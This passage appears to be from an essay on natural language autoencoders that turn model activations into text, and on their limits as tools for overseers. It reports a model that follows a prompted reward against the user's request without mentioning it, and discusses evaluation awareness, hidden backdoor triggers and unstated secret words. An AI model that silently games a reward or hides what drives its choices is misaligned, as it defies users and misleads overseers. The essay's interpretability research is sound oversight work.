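Intervening on the activation is a better test. In one experiment, researchers told Opus 4.6 in a prompt that even numbers would be rewarded, and the user asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one, without mentioning the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description of one activation, rebuilt the activation from both the original and edited descriptions, and steered the model by the difference. It then gave odd numbers much more often. Šekrst and Geld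 accept that the activation affects the choice, but say that it could be a belief, a record of the instructions or just a tendency towards some answers. They make the same objection about evaluation awareness, since a state that tracks how artificial a prompt looks would pass the same tests as a belief about being tested. An overseer could use either state as a warning, but would need to know which it was to say what the model believed.

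Longer training may not solve these problems. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that longer training with the standard method made descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also increased unsupported details. Rewarding descriptions for distinguishing between sets of possible activations, as well as for rebuilding a single activation, limited this increase. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, modified the method so that it produced fewer false claims, but found that longer training could harm performance on some auditing tests.

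Another objection is that the verbaliser may just reconstruct the text around an activation and comment on it. Researchers can test this with models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it, because the word doesn't appear in the models' text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used 12 such models. The verbalisers had been trained on the original models, but their descriptions still named the secret word at 14–27% of positions. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) described the difference between the activations of such a model and its original, and recovered the word for most of the models tested. The verbalisers couldn't have copied the word from the text, though they might have guessed it from the hints.

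However, secret words such as "moon" are easy to express, and the method may be biased towards such concepts. The verbaliser starts by imitating one language model's guesses about what another is thinking, written in the style of a human analyst. It is then penalised for leaving that style, which discourages it from using words in unusual ways. If no existing phrase fitted a concept in an activation, training would push the verbaliser towards the nearest familiar phrase rather than a new one. The penalty that keeps the descriptions readable could therefore hide the concepts for which Hewitt and colleagues want new words.

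Some information may also be hard to describe for reasons unrelated to vocabulary. Researchers can train a model to behave differently when its input contains a secret trigger, and the model may be unable to state the trigger even when other methods can detect it in the activations. The trigger might be easy to write down, such as a particular date. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't know whether their method would find such a trigger.

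The amount of text required also limits how many activations can be described. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing the activation at every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about 5 million tokens. Overseers have to choose which tokens to examine and may miss the ones that matter.

### Unexplained variance and inexpressible concepts

If descriptions explain 60–80% of the variance, the other 20–40% can include information that human language can express, so it doesn't measure what language can't express. Suppose an activation encodes ten independent properties, each responsible for a tenth of the variance, and a description has room for seven. The description will explain 70%, even if the other three properties are as ordinary as the spelling of the last word. Real descriptions must fit within 500 tokens. A complete description can also score badly because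 the reconstructor makes mistakes. The scores of the Claude autoencoders rose steadily as training continued.

A high score wouldn't rule out an inexpressible concept either, because a concept's share of the variance in a model's activations can be very different from its effect on behaviour. Descriptions could explain 99.9% of the variance and still miss a concept that controls whether the model deceives its users.

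To find better evidence for an inexpressible concept, researchers could search the unexplained part of the activations for a direction that changes the model's behaviour when they steer along it. They could then give verbalisers more space, more training and more layers to read, and ask people to use the best description to predict when the direction will be active. If those people failed but others succeeded after studying examples, as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's moves, the concept would be learnable but not yet describable. Someone might still find a good description later, but until then overseers could refer to the concept by a new word defined by those examples, which wouldn't imply that the concept is a familiar one.
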